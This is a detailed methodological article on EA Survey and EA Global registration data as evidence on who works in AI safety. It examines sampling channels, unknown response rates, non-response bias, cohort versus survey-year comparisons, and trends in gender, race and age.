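# Effective altruism community surveys as evidence on who works in AI safety

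## The effective altruism community and its two sources of demographic data

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and social movement whose adherents use evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time, and then do it. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which promotes the movement's principles and supports its community, gives a similar definition on its home page (copy on Longterm Wiki). The movement has no membership roll and nobody has a firm count of its adherents, but the philosopher Peter Singer, one of its founding influences, refers to tens of thousands of people around the world (Singer (2026), in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*).

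Two organisations regularly collect demographic data on the effective altruism community. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, runs the EA Survey, which is open to anyone in the community. CEA holds registration data from its conferences, mainly the EA Global series. Reducing the risks from AI is one of the movement's main causes, and nobody has taken a census of the people who do that work, so the community's demographics sometimes serve as a stand-in for theirs. Neither organisation set out to describe AI safety workers, and how well the community's demographics represent them depends on how much the two groups overlap and on whom each source reaches.

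### From charity to AI risk

*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can. Its members promise to give at least a tenth of their income to the charities that achieve the most with it. Choosing those charities meant comparing how much good each did per dollar, which in practice favored cheap health measures in poor countries, such as bednets and malaria medicine.

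Nothing in the method ties it to global health, though. *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026), an essay by a community member, gives the movement's shorthand for a good cause as "important, neglected, and tractable": it affects many people, few others are working on it, and effort makes a difference. Risk from advanced AI is important to anyone who thinks AI has even a modest chance of killing everyone. It was also neglected for years, when AI safety was a small technical field. Whether anyone could do useful work on it so early was more open to dispute. Global poverty led the early EA Surveys, and support for work on AI risk has risen steadily since the question first appeared, according to Ballan's summary of the 2024 results, *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*

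Forlini recounts that many adherents took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often to work on making sure advanced systems follow human instructions and values. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports close ties between the movement and the leading AI companies. Rethink Priorities, the organisation behind the survey, also gives administrative support to several AI safety groups, including Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

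These links became a political issue in September 2026, when senior figures in the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism in the debate over AI regulation (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Forlini's article explained the movement to readers who had just heard of it, and quoted figures on the gender, race, age and politics of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey. (It credits the survey to the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site where Rethink Priorities publishes the results.) The article correctly presents the figures as describing the movement, and they include people who give to malaria charities and have no professional interest in AI. But a reader who sees them in an article about AI companies and human extinction could easily assume they describe AI safety researchers.

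### The EA Survey

The first EA Survey took place in 2014 as a project of Rethink Charity, according to the EA Forum's entry *Effective Altruism Survey*. Peter Wildeford, who posted the first results, went on to found Rethink Priorities with Marcus Davis in 2018, and the survey now belongs to that organisation. Later editions came out in 2015, 2017, 2018, 2019, 2020, 2022 and 2024. There was no edition in 2016, and the survey has run every two years since 2020, although both the Forum entry and Rethink Priorities' series page, *EA Survey 2024*, call it annual.

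Rethink Priorities' *Please take the EA Survey 2024* invited anyone who broadly identifies with effective altruism or engages with the community, "however loosely", and explained that a number of EA organisations use the results each year to inform their decisions. The choice of questions reflects this practical purpose. Besides demographics, the reports cover how people first got involved, what helps them have an impact, how satisfied they are with the community and which causes they favour. All of this is useful to a group organiser deciding where to recruit, but the questions were not designed to show who works on AI safety. That has to be inferred from the answers of a sample of volunteers whose relation to the whole community is unknown.

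Rethink Priorities has also run smaller surveys between full editions. *Announcing surveys on community health causes and harassment* introduced two in December 2023, one much shorter than the main survey and the other an optional follow-up on harassment. In 2025 the survey team planned an interim "Extra EA Survey" for later that year and the next full edition for 2026.

By early December 2026 there was no public sign of either: no invitation to take part and no results. The Forum's list of survey reports stops with the 2024 edition. The update that Rethink Priorities posted in August 2026 to Valerie's *EA Organisation Updates thread* (2026) covered hiring, a webinar and a report on wild animals, and did not mention an EA Survey. A reader of Ballan's summary asked why there had been no 2025 survey, without a visible answer. None of this proves that Rethink Priorities has dropped the plan.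 It announced the 2022 edition on 31 October and the 2024 edition on 9 December, so a 2026 edition could still open before the year ends. (The mental health survey behind Rethink Wellbeing's *How Are EAs Really Doing?* is a separate project by a different organisation with a confusingly similar name.)

The 2024 edition is therefore the newest, and its answers date from around December 2024. Rethink Priorities released the demographics in February 2025, the geography in August and the cause ratings only in December 2025, so a report published a year ago may describe opinions that are two years old. This lag matters because AI safety is changing fast.

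### Conference registrations

CEA's demographic data come from registration for its events. The EA Global conferences began in 2015, and CEA chooses attendees from those who apply. Regional conferences, called EAGx, are generally open to people newer to the movement. CEA needs registration data to select attendees and plan the events, but the data also provide a demographic profile of those who come.

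The two sources select people differently. The survey data covers people who chose to spend about ten minutes on a form, while the EA Global data covers people who wanted to travel to a conference and were admitted by CEA. CEA treats EA Global attendance as a rough sign that someone has begun to take substantial action on EA principles and is a step beyond those who attend an EAGx event, but it acknowledges that this will often be wrong for individuals.

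The two sources are also connected. CEA helped Rethink Priorities build the 2024 survey form and donated a $1,000 prize for one randomly chosen respondent to give to a charity. Many of the same people presumably appear in both datasets. Agreement between the survey and the conference data is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two unrelated samples would be.

### Community members, AI prioritisers and AI safety workers

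Three groups get mixed up in discussions of these data. The first is the community itself, which consists of people who identify with effective altruism or take part in it. It has no membership roll, so who belongs depends on how people describe themselves, and those descriptions change. For example, eNCA reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has a reputation as a key figure in the movement's early days but now denies any link.

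In the survey, an "AI prioritiser" is a respondent who rates AI risk as the top priority among causes. The survey cannot identify people who hold this view but did not respond. People can prioritise AI risk without believing that catastrophe is likely. According to Olvera, those who put the chance of human extinction from AI above 50% are a loud minority even within AI safety.

The AI safety workforce means people whose main work is reducing risks from advanced AI. Some do technical research, some work on governance, and others handle operations at AI safety organisations.

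Suppose a software engineer gives a tenth of her salary to a malaria charity and goes to her city's EA meetings. She belongs to the community, but she is neither an AI prioritiser nor an AI safety worker. After some reading she decides that AI risk matters more than malaria, which makes her an AI prioritiser too, though she still writes software for a bank. Then she takes a job testing AI models for dangerous behaviour, which puts her in all three groups. A few years later she has stopped going to meetings and no longer thinks of herself as an effective altruist, so she has left the community but is still in the other two groups. If she then comes to believe that pandemics are the greater danger but stays in the job because she likes it, she is only an AI safety worker.

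Two people near her illustrate the other combinations. Her brother, an accountant who has never heard of effective altruism, thinks no problem is more serious than AI, but he belongs to neither the community nor the workforce. The finance manager at her workplace is a committed effective altruist who would put animal welfare first, so belongs to both without prioritising AI.

The EA Survey has a fair chance of reaching the engineer while she goes to meetings. Once she drifts away, it will probably miss her, even though her work has not changed. It will never reach her brother. Olvera has the impression that such cases are becoming common because AI safety now has its own training programmes, many people join out of concern about AI and not through effective altruism, and the field is turning into a separate movement. This is one insider's observation and is not based on a count, but if it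 is right, the community data cover a shrinking share of the workforce.

The survey measures respondents' opinions directly but their jobs only indirectly. Respondents name their main career strategy, such as research or earning to give (taking well-paid work to donate). "Research" covers a malaria economist as well as someone who studies language models.

### Reading the scales and the trends

Respondents rate each cause on a five-point scale according to how much of the movement's resources it should receive. According to Ballan's summary, the scale runs from little or nothing, through some resources, significant resources and near-top priority, to top priority. Respondents rate each cause separately, so they can place both AI risk and global poverty near the top. The ratings reflect views on what the movement should do, so a respondent who thinks AI risk deserves the most money may work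 on something else.

One can summarise such ratings by their average or by the share of respondents who chose the top rating, and the results can differ. In 2024, animal welfare averaged slightly below biosecurity (the prevention of pandemics and biological attacks) but drew comparatively many top ratings, because opinion about it was more divided. A count of AI prioritisers includes only respondents who gave AI risk the top rating and leaves out those who consider it a near-top priority, so it will be much smaller than the number who take the problem seriously.

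The cause labels are also somewhat ambiguous. While the 2024 survey was open, a respondent objected that "mental health" could mean either treating mental illness in the world generally or supporting the wellbeing of effective altruists. Rethink Priorities agreed to add a clarifying phrase, but some people may already have answered by then.

Respondents rate their own involvement in effective altruism on a separate five-point engagement scale. The reports group levels 4 and 5 as high engagement and levels 1 to 3 as low. In the report on cause ratings from the 2020 edition, Moss and Schmiess found that support for longtermist causes, the survey's shorthand for catastrophic risks including AI, rises with engagement. A survey that draws mostly highly engaged people will therefore tend to overstate how much the whole community cares about AI. Because the scale does not measure involvement in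 AI safety, a full-time AI safety researcher with few ties to effective altruism could truthfully answer 2.

Claims that the community is changing rest on one of two comparisons. The first is between survey years, for example between everyone who answered in 2022 and everyone who answered in 2024. The second is between cohorts within a single edition, where a cohort is all the respondents who first got involved in the same year. The members of an old cohort who answer today are only the ones who stayed, so a chart of cohorts doesn't show everyone who was recruited each year.

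An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose 100 people join a movement in 2016, 40 teachers and 60 engineers, and every member answers every survey. By 2024, half of those teachers and a quarter of those engineers have left, leaving 20 teachers and 45 engineers. Another 50 people, 20 teachers and 30 engineers, joined in 2023.

| Who answers | Teachers | Engineers | Share of teachers |
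|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey, everyone | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| 2024 survey, 2016 cohort | 20 | 45 | 31% |
| 2024 survey, 2023 cohort | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| 2024 survey, everyone | 40 | 75 | 35% |

Teachers made up 40% of the newcomers in both cohorts, but they left faster than other members. As a result, their share falls from 40% to 35% across survey years and rises from 31% to 40% across cohorts. The rise could be mistaken for success in recruiting teachers. In a real survey, where many members do not answer, a change in who responds could produce the same figures without anyone leaving.

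Tracking the same people from one survey to the next helps to separate these explanations. Rethink Priorities can do this for respondents who log in or give the same email address each time, but it cannot tell whether someone missing from a later survey has left the movement or skipped that survey.

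## How people come to answer the EA Survey

Rethink Priorities recruits respondents to the EA Survey by publishing a link and asking organisations and individuals to share it. A conventional pollster would draw names at random from a sampling frame, meaning a list that covers the population (such as an electoral register), and follow up with those people until most of them had answered. The EA Survey has no such list, so its sample depends on who happens to see the link and chooses to respond.

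### How the link spreads

McGeoch and Hurford wrote in 2017 that the survey team had approached more than 300 individuals and groups for that year's edition. The link went out through newsletters, mailing lists, Facebook groups, forums and a Slack workspace, and by email to people who had answered in 2014 or 2015. Each outlet's link had its own tag, such as "80k-nl" for the newsletter of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, so the team could see where each respondent had come from. Anyone who saw the link could forward it, and recent editions provide a separate link for sharing.

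A person appears in the data only if they follow an outlet that carries the link, notice it before the survey closes, think the invitation applies to them and fill in the form. People drop out at each step, mostly without leaving a record.

The main outlets vary a good deal between editions. The 2018 column below uses counts from Whetstone and Hurford's *EA Survey 2018 Series* (2018), and the 2022 column uses counts from the survey team's reply to a reader.

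| How respondents reached the survey | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| EA Newsletter | 35% | 6% |
| EA Forum | 12% | 29% |
| 80,000 Hours | 6% | 21% |
| Link shared by a friend or respondent | 12% | 12% |
| Email to past respondents | 5% | 8% |

The survey team thinks timing explains much of the shift. Many people read both the Forum and the newsletter and use whichever link they see first. The tags are therefore only a rough guide to the outlets that respondents follow. In 2017, only 73% of people who used the EA Newsletter's link said they had heard of the survey there.

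A link on LessWrong, a forum where people have long worried about AI, brought in 27 respondents in 2022, less than 1% of the total. That is far too few to explain much of the respondents' interest in AI, though other LessWrong readers may have arrived through the EA Forum.

### Why there is no response rate

The EA Survey's response rate, the share of invited people who reply, cannot be calculated because nobody knows how many people were invited. Adding up the newsletter's subscribers and the Forum's users would not give that number, because these are often the same people, many of them never open the email or the post, and an unknown number of others received the link from a friend.

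Rough rates are possible for a few groups whose size is known. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* compared the number of respondents from such groups with outside counts:

- In a Slack workspace shared by CEA, 80,000 Hours and an Oxford research institute, 11 of the 28 people who answered a poll had taken the survey (39%).
- 613 respondents called themselves members of the EA Forum, which had about 1,522 active accounts (40%).
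- 907 respondents belonged to local groups, whose organisers estimated 2,124 regular attendees between them (43%).

Rethink Priorities concluded from these figures that the survey had reached about 40% of highly engaged people. In a fourth comparison, only 19% of Giving What We Can's members had appeared in the 2018 survey. The team set this comparison aside because many people who take the giving pledge have no other involvement in the community.

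The 40% rate is uncertain. The Slack poll was voluntary, and people who ignore surveys probably also ignore polls about surveys, which would push the figure up. But group organisers tend to round up their attendance, which would push it down.

The 2019 sample contained 926 highly engaged people, so a response rate of 40% implies about 2,315 in the whole community. For moderately engaged people (level 3 on the five-point scale), the team could only guess that the rate was between 10% and 30%. It estimated that levels 3 to 5 together included about 6,500 people, with a 90% interval of roughly 4,700 to 10,000.

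### Why nobody can check whether the sample is representative

Ordinary opinion polls also miss people, and pollsters correct for it by weighting. If a census shows that half of all adults are women but only 40% of respondents are, the pollster counts each woman's answers more heavily. Effective altruism has no comparable source for the true proportions, and Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* concludes that it is impossible to know how representative the sample is.

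Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, a longer discussion from the same period, considers weighting the results to match a group of known composition, such as the members of the main EA Facebook group. The weighted results would at best describe the Facebook group, and only if the members who ignored the survey resembled the members of the same sex and country who answered it.

Another option is to survey the general public at random and pick out the effective altruists. Rethink Priorities surveyed about 6,000 Americans to find out how many had heard of the movement. Around 150 plausibly knew what it was, and between one and three seemed to have any real involvement. At that rate, finding 300 involved people would require surveying between 600,000 and 1.8 million people.

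Rethink Priorities also discusses respondent-driven sampling, a technique for surveying hidden populations. A few initial participants recruit others, who then recruit more, and the researchers give less weight to people with many connections because referrals were more likely to reach them. The EA Survey already spreads partly through friends, but the team has not measured who is connected to whom, and it worried that relying more on referrals could make the sample worse.

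The team is left with sensitivity testing. It splits respondents by referring outlet, engagement, or how quickly they answered, and checks how much a result changes between groups. If the result is about the same in every group, having too many people from one of them hardly distorts it.

### What the recruitment channel changes

Some results vary a lot depending on how respondents reached the survey. In 2020, men made up 59% of the respondents who came through a shared link and 83% of those whom the team emailed because they had taken part before. The second figure suggests how a skewed sample can perpetuate itself, since each edition recruits partly from respondents to earlier ones. Rethink Priorities does not treat 59% and 83% as realistic limits for the whole community, because neither channel could plausibly represent nearly everyone in it.

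The breakdown by race came out of a disagreement about the 2020 results. WANBAM, a mentoring network for women, trans and non-binary people, reported that 40% of its latest 120 mentees were people of colour, a much higher share than in the survey, and suspected that the difference was related to who was completing the survey. The survey team replied that a network whose mission includes diversity was a poor benchmark for the whole community. It also checked the channels and found that in almost all of them, between 17% and 28% of respondents had chosen something other than "white" alone.

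The exception was an email to local group organisers, where the share was 36%. The team was not surprised, because a separate survey had found that only 47% of organisers were white. Organisers are more international than the membership as a whole because many groups are in countries where most people are not white, and small groups need an organiser as much as large ones do.

The effect of a channel like this on the overall result depends on how much of the sample it supplies. Suppose 36% of respondents from the organisers' email are non-white, compared with 22% from every other channel. The overall share is then 22.7% if the email supplies 5% of the sample and 25.5% if it supplies a quarter. That is a visible change, but no mixture of the 2020 channels could have produced WANBAM's 40%, because an average cannot exceed its largest component.

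This is decent evidence that the choice of outlets did not create the survey's white majority. But non-white readers of the Forum might be less likely to answer than white readers, and some parts of the community may follow none of the outlets. McGeoch and Hurford acknowledged the second problem in 2017.

### Uneven response and the confidence interval

The demographic reports give many of their figures with a 95% confidence interval. In 2024, for example, 68.8% of respondents were men, with an interval from 66.7% to 70.9%. The calculation does not show that there is a 95% chance that the true share of men in the community lies in that range.

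The usual formula for the half-width of the interval is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share in the sample and n is the number of people who answered the question. With p = 0.688 and n = 1,916, the result is 2.1 percentage points, which matches the published interval. Nothing else goes into the formula. It assumes that respondents are a random draw from the population, and it measures how far a random draw of that size would typically stray from the truth by luck. If men and women differ in their willingness to answer, the resulting error, known as non-response bias, comes on top and the interval does not include it.

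A hypothetical community of 6,000 men and 4,000 women shows how large that error can be. The survey reaches everyone, but 24% of the men answer and only 16% of the women do.

| | Men | Women | Share of men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community | 6,000 | 4,000 | 60% |
| Answer the survey | 1,440 | 640 | 69% |

The sample has 2,080 people, almost exactly as many as the real survey in 2024, and its confidence interval runs from 67% to 71%, far above the true share of 60%. A bigger sample does not correct the error. If both response rates double, to 48% and 32%, the interval narrows to between 68% and 71%, but the estimate is still nine points too high.

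The ratio of the two response rates does all the damage. In this example men are one and a half times as likely to answer as women, so the ratio of men to women rises from 1.5 in the community to 2.25 in the sample. The error can equally well go the other way. If women were one and a half times as likely to answer, a sample that was 69% male would come from a community that was 77% male. Anyone who knew the two rates could undo the error by counting each man 1/0.24 times and each woman 1/0.16 times, which gives back the 6,000 and the 4,000. Nobody knows the rates for the EA Survey. (McGeoch and Hurford used a more extreme invented case, in which a community that is one-third male yields a sample that is 80% male.)

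Changes between editions of the survey are more reliable than the figures from any single edition, as long as response bias stays about the same. If men are always one and a half times as likely as others to answer, every edition overstates their share, but a real change in the community still shows up in roughly the right direction and size. If that ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.35 between two editions, the share of men in the sample can fall from 69% to 67% without any change in the community, and changes between editions are often no bigger than that.

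### Less engaged members and energetic organisers

There is no direct evidence that men and women answer the survey at different rates, but heavily involved people almost certainly answer at a higher rate than others. They come across the link more often and care more about the results. The survey team says it recruits very few people at the two lowest levels of engagement, who may have read a few articles or only heard of the movement.

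In the 2019 estimates, about 56% of respondents at engagement levels 3 to 5 were highly engaged. The true figure for the community was about 49% if the survey reached 30% of the people at level 3, and about 24% if it reached only 10% of them. Support for work on AI risk rises with engagement, so a correction would probably lower the share of AI prioritisers. The size of the correction depends on the share of level 3 people the survey reached, which nobody has measured.

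The survey may miss casual donors as well as some of the best-known people in the field. One reader of the 2022 results had given money and read about effective altruism for years without any contact with the community. He said he often met other lawyers who donated to its charities but saw no point in getting involved. Rethink Priorities had heard that some senior figures feared their answers would identify them, and thought that the most involved people might also be too busy to respond.

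Local organisers add a different kind of distortion by encouraging their members to respond. While the 2024 survey was open, one organiser asked for the closing date because he was planning how to get his members to fill it in. Rethink Priorities wants organisers to do this, and it raises the number of replies. But a city with a persistent organiser will look bigger than an equally large city without one, and if the organiser moves away, the next survey will show a decline even if the community hasn't shrunk. For this reason, Rethink Priorities warns against reading changes in a city's share of respondents as growth or decline.

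The effect is strongest in small places. Estonia supplied 1.9% of respondents in 2024, or about 40 people. A few reminders in a group chat could change that number considerably. If most respondents from a small country answered because their group leader asked them, it will also look as if nearly every effective altruist there belongs to a group.

### The drop between 2022 and 2024

The EA Survey had 3,567 respondents in 2022 and 2,078 in 2024, a fall of 42%. The survey team has not published an explanation, and several are plausible.

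The simplest explanation is that people had less time to respond in 2024 than in 2022. In 2022, the team moved the deadline from 1 December to the end of the month, which gave people two months to answer (Moss and Sleegers, *Announcing EA Survey 2022*, 2022). The 2024 survey was due to close on 31 December, so unless the team extended it, people had about three weeks, including Christmas. The form's length is a less likely explanation, since both editions took about ten minutes.

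The movement may also have shrunk. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of effective altruism's largest donors, collapsed in November 2022, while that year's survey was open. Respondents who answered after the collapse were somewhat less satisfied with the community than the 2022 sample as a whole, and the EA Newsletter's subscriber numbers stopped growing afterwards. A smaller movement would produce fewer replies even if the survey reached the same proportion of its members.

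An earlier, smaller drop shows how hard it is to choose between such explanations. The number of respondents fell from 2,513 in 2019 to 2,166 in 2020, and some readers took this as a sign that the community was stagnating. The survey team estimated that it had reached about 35% of highly engaged people in 2020, compared with 40% the year before. If the community had stayed the same size, that change alone would have reduced the number of respondents to 2,199, very close to the actual number. The team blamed the questionnaire, which had become much longer since 2018. Its argument is reasonable, but it rests on the same rough comparisons as the 40% estimate, and an error of a few percentage points in either rate would undermine it.

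The 2022 and 2024 surveys provide some evidence about individuals, because about 90% of respondents in each were traceable. The team compared the two sets after a reader suggested that left-wing members had left because of the movement's scandals. Of the roughly 3,200 traceable people from 2022 in the published counts, about 2,470 (77%) did not appear in the 2024 data.

It would be a mistake to conclude that three quarters of the community left in two years, since the missing include people who merely skipped the survey or used a new email address. Let s be the share of the 2022 respondents who were still in the community in 2024, and r the share of those who answered again in a traceable way. The data fix only the product:

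s × r = 0.23

Perhaps everyone stayed in the community and 23% answered again. Or perhaps 77% stayed and 30% of them answered, or 46% stayed and half of them answered. If the survey reaches only about 40% of even its keenest audience in a given year, a large part of the 77% who did not answer again could simply have skipped the survey. But people who have answered once are presumably more likely than others to answer again, so more of them may have left than the 40% figure suggests.

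Comparisons between groups are more informative, because ordinary forgetfulness should affect all of them about equally. Of the respondents who called themselves left-wing in 2022, 77% were missing in 2024, compared with 73% of the centre-left and 74% of the centre. Those on the right and centre-right were missing at higher rates, but there were only 79 of them in 2022. These figures give little support to the theory of a left-wing exodus. Among left-wing respondents who answered both times, 27% had moved to the centre-left, so part of the change in the community's politics came from people changing their answers.

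The tracking also identified only about 730 people who answered both editions, roughly a third of the 2024 total. Comparisons between the two editions are therefore mostly between different people, and a change of a few percentage points could easily come from turnover in respondents.

### Access to the data

Outsiders could once examine such questions themselves. The 2017 team published its anonymised raw data and analysis code on a public website. In 2018 Whetstone and Hurford published a more heavily edited file. They removed cities, birth years and free-text answers, obscured countries, replaced exact ages with ranges, and left out everyone who had refused all forms of data sharing. *EA Survey 2019 Series* still mentions a forthcoming public dataset, which would omit the universities respondents had attended.

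In 2020 Rethink Priorities announced that it would not release an anonymised dataset from that year's survey. It said that preparing the file took time and that some people avoided the survey because they feared being identified in the data. To prevent this, the team had obscured the data so thoroughly that nobody could reproduce many of the published results, which defeated much of the purpose of releasing it. One reader suggested adding random noise to protect individuals, and the team said it had considered a simulated dataset but that this would take even more work. In the same edition, responses went to CEA with names and email addresses attached unless the respondent opted out.

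Since then, people with a question that the reports do not answer have had to ask the survey team. The team encourages such requests, and in 2024 Rethink Priorities said it could often produce a custom analysis within a day. This works well for a group organiser who wants to know the average age in her city, but less well for a researcher who wants to know, for example, how the gender balance among AI prioritisers would change if less engaged people were given more weight, because nobody outside the team could check the calculation.

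## Gender, race and age of respondents from 2014 to 2024

The typical respondent to the EA Survey has always been a young man, and in every edition with published race figures most respondents have been white. The survey team's report on the 2024 demographics includes appendices that recalculate the main figures for earlier editions:

| Survey year | Men | Women | White | Mean age | Median age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
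| 2014 | 75.9% | 22.5% | – | 27.4 | 25 |
| 2015 | 73.8% | 24.2% | – | 28.4 | 26 |
| 2017 | 71.8% | 26.1% | 88.5% | 29.7 | 27 |
| 2018 | 67.9% | 29.8% | 83.4% | 31.0 | 28 |
| 2019 | 70.2% | 27.5% | 80.5% | 30.7 | 28 |
| 2020 | 70.5% | 26.5% | 81.5% | 29.7 | 27 |
| 2022 | 66.2% | 29.3% | 78.0% | 30.6 | 29 |
| 2024 | 68.8% | 26.3% | 75.0% | 32.4 | 31 |

The shares of men and women do not add up to 100% because some respondents are non-binary or describe their gender in their own words. This third group grew from 1.6% of respondents in 2014 to 4.9% in 2024. Over the same period, the share of men fell by 7.1 percentage points and the share of women rose by only 3.8. Most of the change had happened by 2018, when the share of women was higher than in any later survey.

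These figures sometimes differ from the ones the survey team published at the time. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* analysed 2,607 people, after dropping those who did not call themselves effective altruists. The later appendix counts the gender of 2,651 people for the same year, so it must include some whom the original analysis left out. In its report on the 2019 edition, Rethink Charity warned that different researchers had used different inclusion rules, which could distort comparisons over time. The appendices are therefore a better basis for trends than the figures originally published. The choice matters a lot for race but hardly at all for gender, where the original 2018 report had 67% men and the appendix has 67.9%.

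All of these figures cover everyone who answered, whatever they think about AI, and the gender balance among AI prioritisers may be different.

### The fall in women between 2022 and 2024

In 2022, 950 of the 3,245 respondents who gave their gender were women (29.3%). In 2024, women made up 504 of 1,916 (26.3%). The sample shrank between the two surveys, with the number of women falling by 47% and the number of men by 39%.

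Random variation alone would produce some difference between two samples. The standard error of the difference measures how much:

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of women in the two years, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people who gave their gender. With the published counts,

SE = √( 0.2928 × 0.7072/3,245 + 0.2630 × 0.7370/1,916 ) = 0.0128

or 1.28 percentage points. The fall of 2.97 points is 2.31 times as large, which exceeds the usual threshold of 1.96. If the share of women had not changed, two random samples of this size would differ by at least this much only about 2% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 0.5 to 5.5 points.

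The formula treats the two samples as separate, although about 730 people are known to have answered both times. Most of them have the same gender in both years, so accounting for the overlap would lower the standard error to about 1.1 points and make the result somewhat stronger.

The evidence for the 2024 fall in the share of women is not overwhelming, however. The share of men rose from 66.2% to 68.8%, but the same test gives a ratio of 1.91 for that rise, which narrowly misses the threshold. The fall also looks less like a turning point in the context of the whole series. The share of women changed by enough to pass the test in three of the seven steps from one edition to the next, rising by 3.6 points in 2018 and 2.8 points in 2022 and then falling in 2024. That fall returned the share to its 2017 and 2020 level.

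The two editions with the highest shares of women, 2018 and 2022, were also the two in which the most people gave their gender. Among the six editions since 2017, the three smallest samples have the three lowest shares of women. Six data points cannot prove much, but this pattern would be expected if women make up a larger share of the people reached only by wide publicity than of the core audience. If so, a smaller sample would contain a lower share of women even if nobody had left the community.

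Like the confidence intervals, the test accounts only for random sampling error, and the mix of recruitment channels changed a great deal between the two surveys. In 2024, 14.6% of respondents came through Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. In 2022, the survey team did not list the blog as an outlet, and all unlisted outlets together supplied about 4% of the sample. The blog's readers are disproportionately men. In 2024, 29% of men but only 13% of women named it as important in getting them involved in effective altruism, so women made up roughly 14% of those who named it.

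Suppose that women also made up 14% of the people who came to the survey from the blog, and that the blog supplied 4% of the sample in 2022. The share of women in all the other channels must then have been 29.9% that year. If it was still 29.9% in 2024, the overall share of women would have been

0.146 × 14% + 0.854 × 29.9% = 27.6%

This one change of channel would account for more than half of the fall.

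Direct email may explain the rest. It brought in 29.4% of respondents in 2024, whereas the email to past respondents brought in 8% in 2022. Of the past respondents whom Rethink Priorities emailed in 2020, 83% were men and at most 17% were women. If that was still true of direct email in 2022 and 2024, the two changes together would have lowered the share of women to about 24%, which is further than it fell. The assumption could easily be wrong, since the 2022 respondents available for emailing included more women than those of 2020. But the calculation shows that a changed mix of respondents could explain the whole fall. The survey team could settle much of this by publishing the gender balance for each channel, as it did for 2020.

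### More women in newer cohorts

In the 2024 survey, respondents who got involved recently were more likely to be women and less likely to be white than those who got involved long ago. The 2022 survey showed the same pattern for gender and a weaker one for race. Either the community now recruits a larger share of women and non-white people than it used to, or it recruited similar shares all along and they left faster than others.

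In the invented movement of teachers and engineers, faster dropout alone made recruitment seem to improve. Sleegers and Moss give a similar example with men and women in *EA Survey 2022*. Fifty men and fifty women join every year from 2018, and each cohort then loses five men and ten women a year. By 2020, the 2018 cohort has 40 men and 30 women left, so it is 43% women.

A single survey cannot distinguish the two explanations, but a series of surveys can, because they make different predictions about what happens to one cohort over time. In the example, the share of women in the 2018 cohort would develop like this:

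| Explanation | 2018 survey | 2019 survey | 2020 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women leave faster | 50% | 47% | 43% |
| The cohort had fewer women from the start | 43% | 43% | 43% |

Sleegers and Moss made this comparison with the real data, following each cohort through the editions up to 2022. They compared men with everyone else because too few non-binary respondents took part to analyse separately. In some of the newer cohorts, the share of men seemed to be higher in later surveys, which would happen if others were leaving faster. On closer inspection, they found no consistent or significant trend and concluded that they had no evidence of a difference in dropout between men and women.

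That favours recruitment as the explanation, and there was at least some deliberate effort to make the community more diverse. CEA published a statement on diversity and inclusion in 2018 and made community health one of its main projects. But the test could easily have missed a moderate difference in dropout. If a cohort has 300 respondents in each of two surveys and about 30% of them are women, that share has to change by more than seven percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant.

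Much smaller changes would be enough to produce a visible pattern across cohorts. Wildeford estimated that roughly 60% of people are still involved in effective altruism four or five years after they join, by comparing the years in which respondents said they had joined with the number of people who took the survey in those years. Matching email addresses gave him only about 27%, but that method misses people who change theirs. If the true figures were 63% for men and 53% for women, a cohort that began with 30% women would have 26.5% after five years. That fall of 3.5 points is about half of what the comparison of a single cohort could detect. Looking at many cohorts together makes small changes in the same direction easier to detect, but the oldest cohorts are very small, so their figures fluctuate.

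The trend across survey years also counts against the recruitment explanation. If each new cohort has a higher share of women than the last, and men and women leave at the same rate, the overall share of women should rise as newcomers replace those who leave. It was 29.8% in 2018 and 26.3% in 2024. Faster dropout among women would explain both the pattern across cohorts and the lack of a rise across years. So would the survey becoming worse at reaching women who had been involved for a while.

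Answers to other questions in the 2024 survey make some extra dropout plausible. Respondents who were not men were less satisfied with the community than men (6.9 compared with 7.2 out of 10) and less confident that they would still be involved in three years (an average of 5.4 compared with 5.6 on a seven-point scale). These gaps are small, and the respondents had not left the community. The comparison of cohorts is more direct evidence, but it ends in 2022, before the share of women fell. The survey team left the question of dropout for a later post in its 2024 report. Until someone repeats the comparison with the 2024 answers, it is hard to say whether the community has become better at recruiting women or has been losing them faster than men.

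The recruitment explanation is better supported for race. The share of white respondents has fallen across both survey years and cohorts, as expected if newcomers are less likely to be white and people of all races leave at the same rate. In 2024, white and non-white respondents also gave almost identical answers about whether they expected to stay.

When Sleegers and Moss followed the cohorts through successive surveys, only the 2017 edition stood out on race. They write in the main text that it had more white respondents than later editions, but in a footnote they write that it had fewer and suggest that non-white members may have left between 2017 and 2018. The recalculated figure for 2017, 88.5% white, supports the main text. They corrected the race charts after publication, and the footnote may be left over from the earlier version. In any case, they consider the 2017 data often odd.

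### How the coding of race changes the trend

Respondents can tick more than one box in the question about race. Someone who ticks both "white" and "Hispanic" could be counted as white, as non-white or in a separate mixed group, and the survey team has not always classified such respondents the same way.

Rethink Charity reported that 86.9% of respondents in 2019 identified as white, counting everyone who ticked "white", including those who also ticked another category. The survey team later reported that 80.5% had ticked only "white", 6.4% had ticked "white" and something else, and 13.1% had not ticked it. The recalculated series also gives 80.5%, so it counts as white only those who chose no other category.

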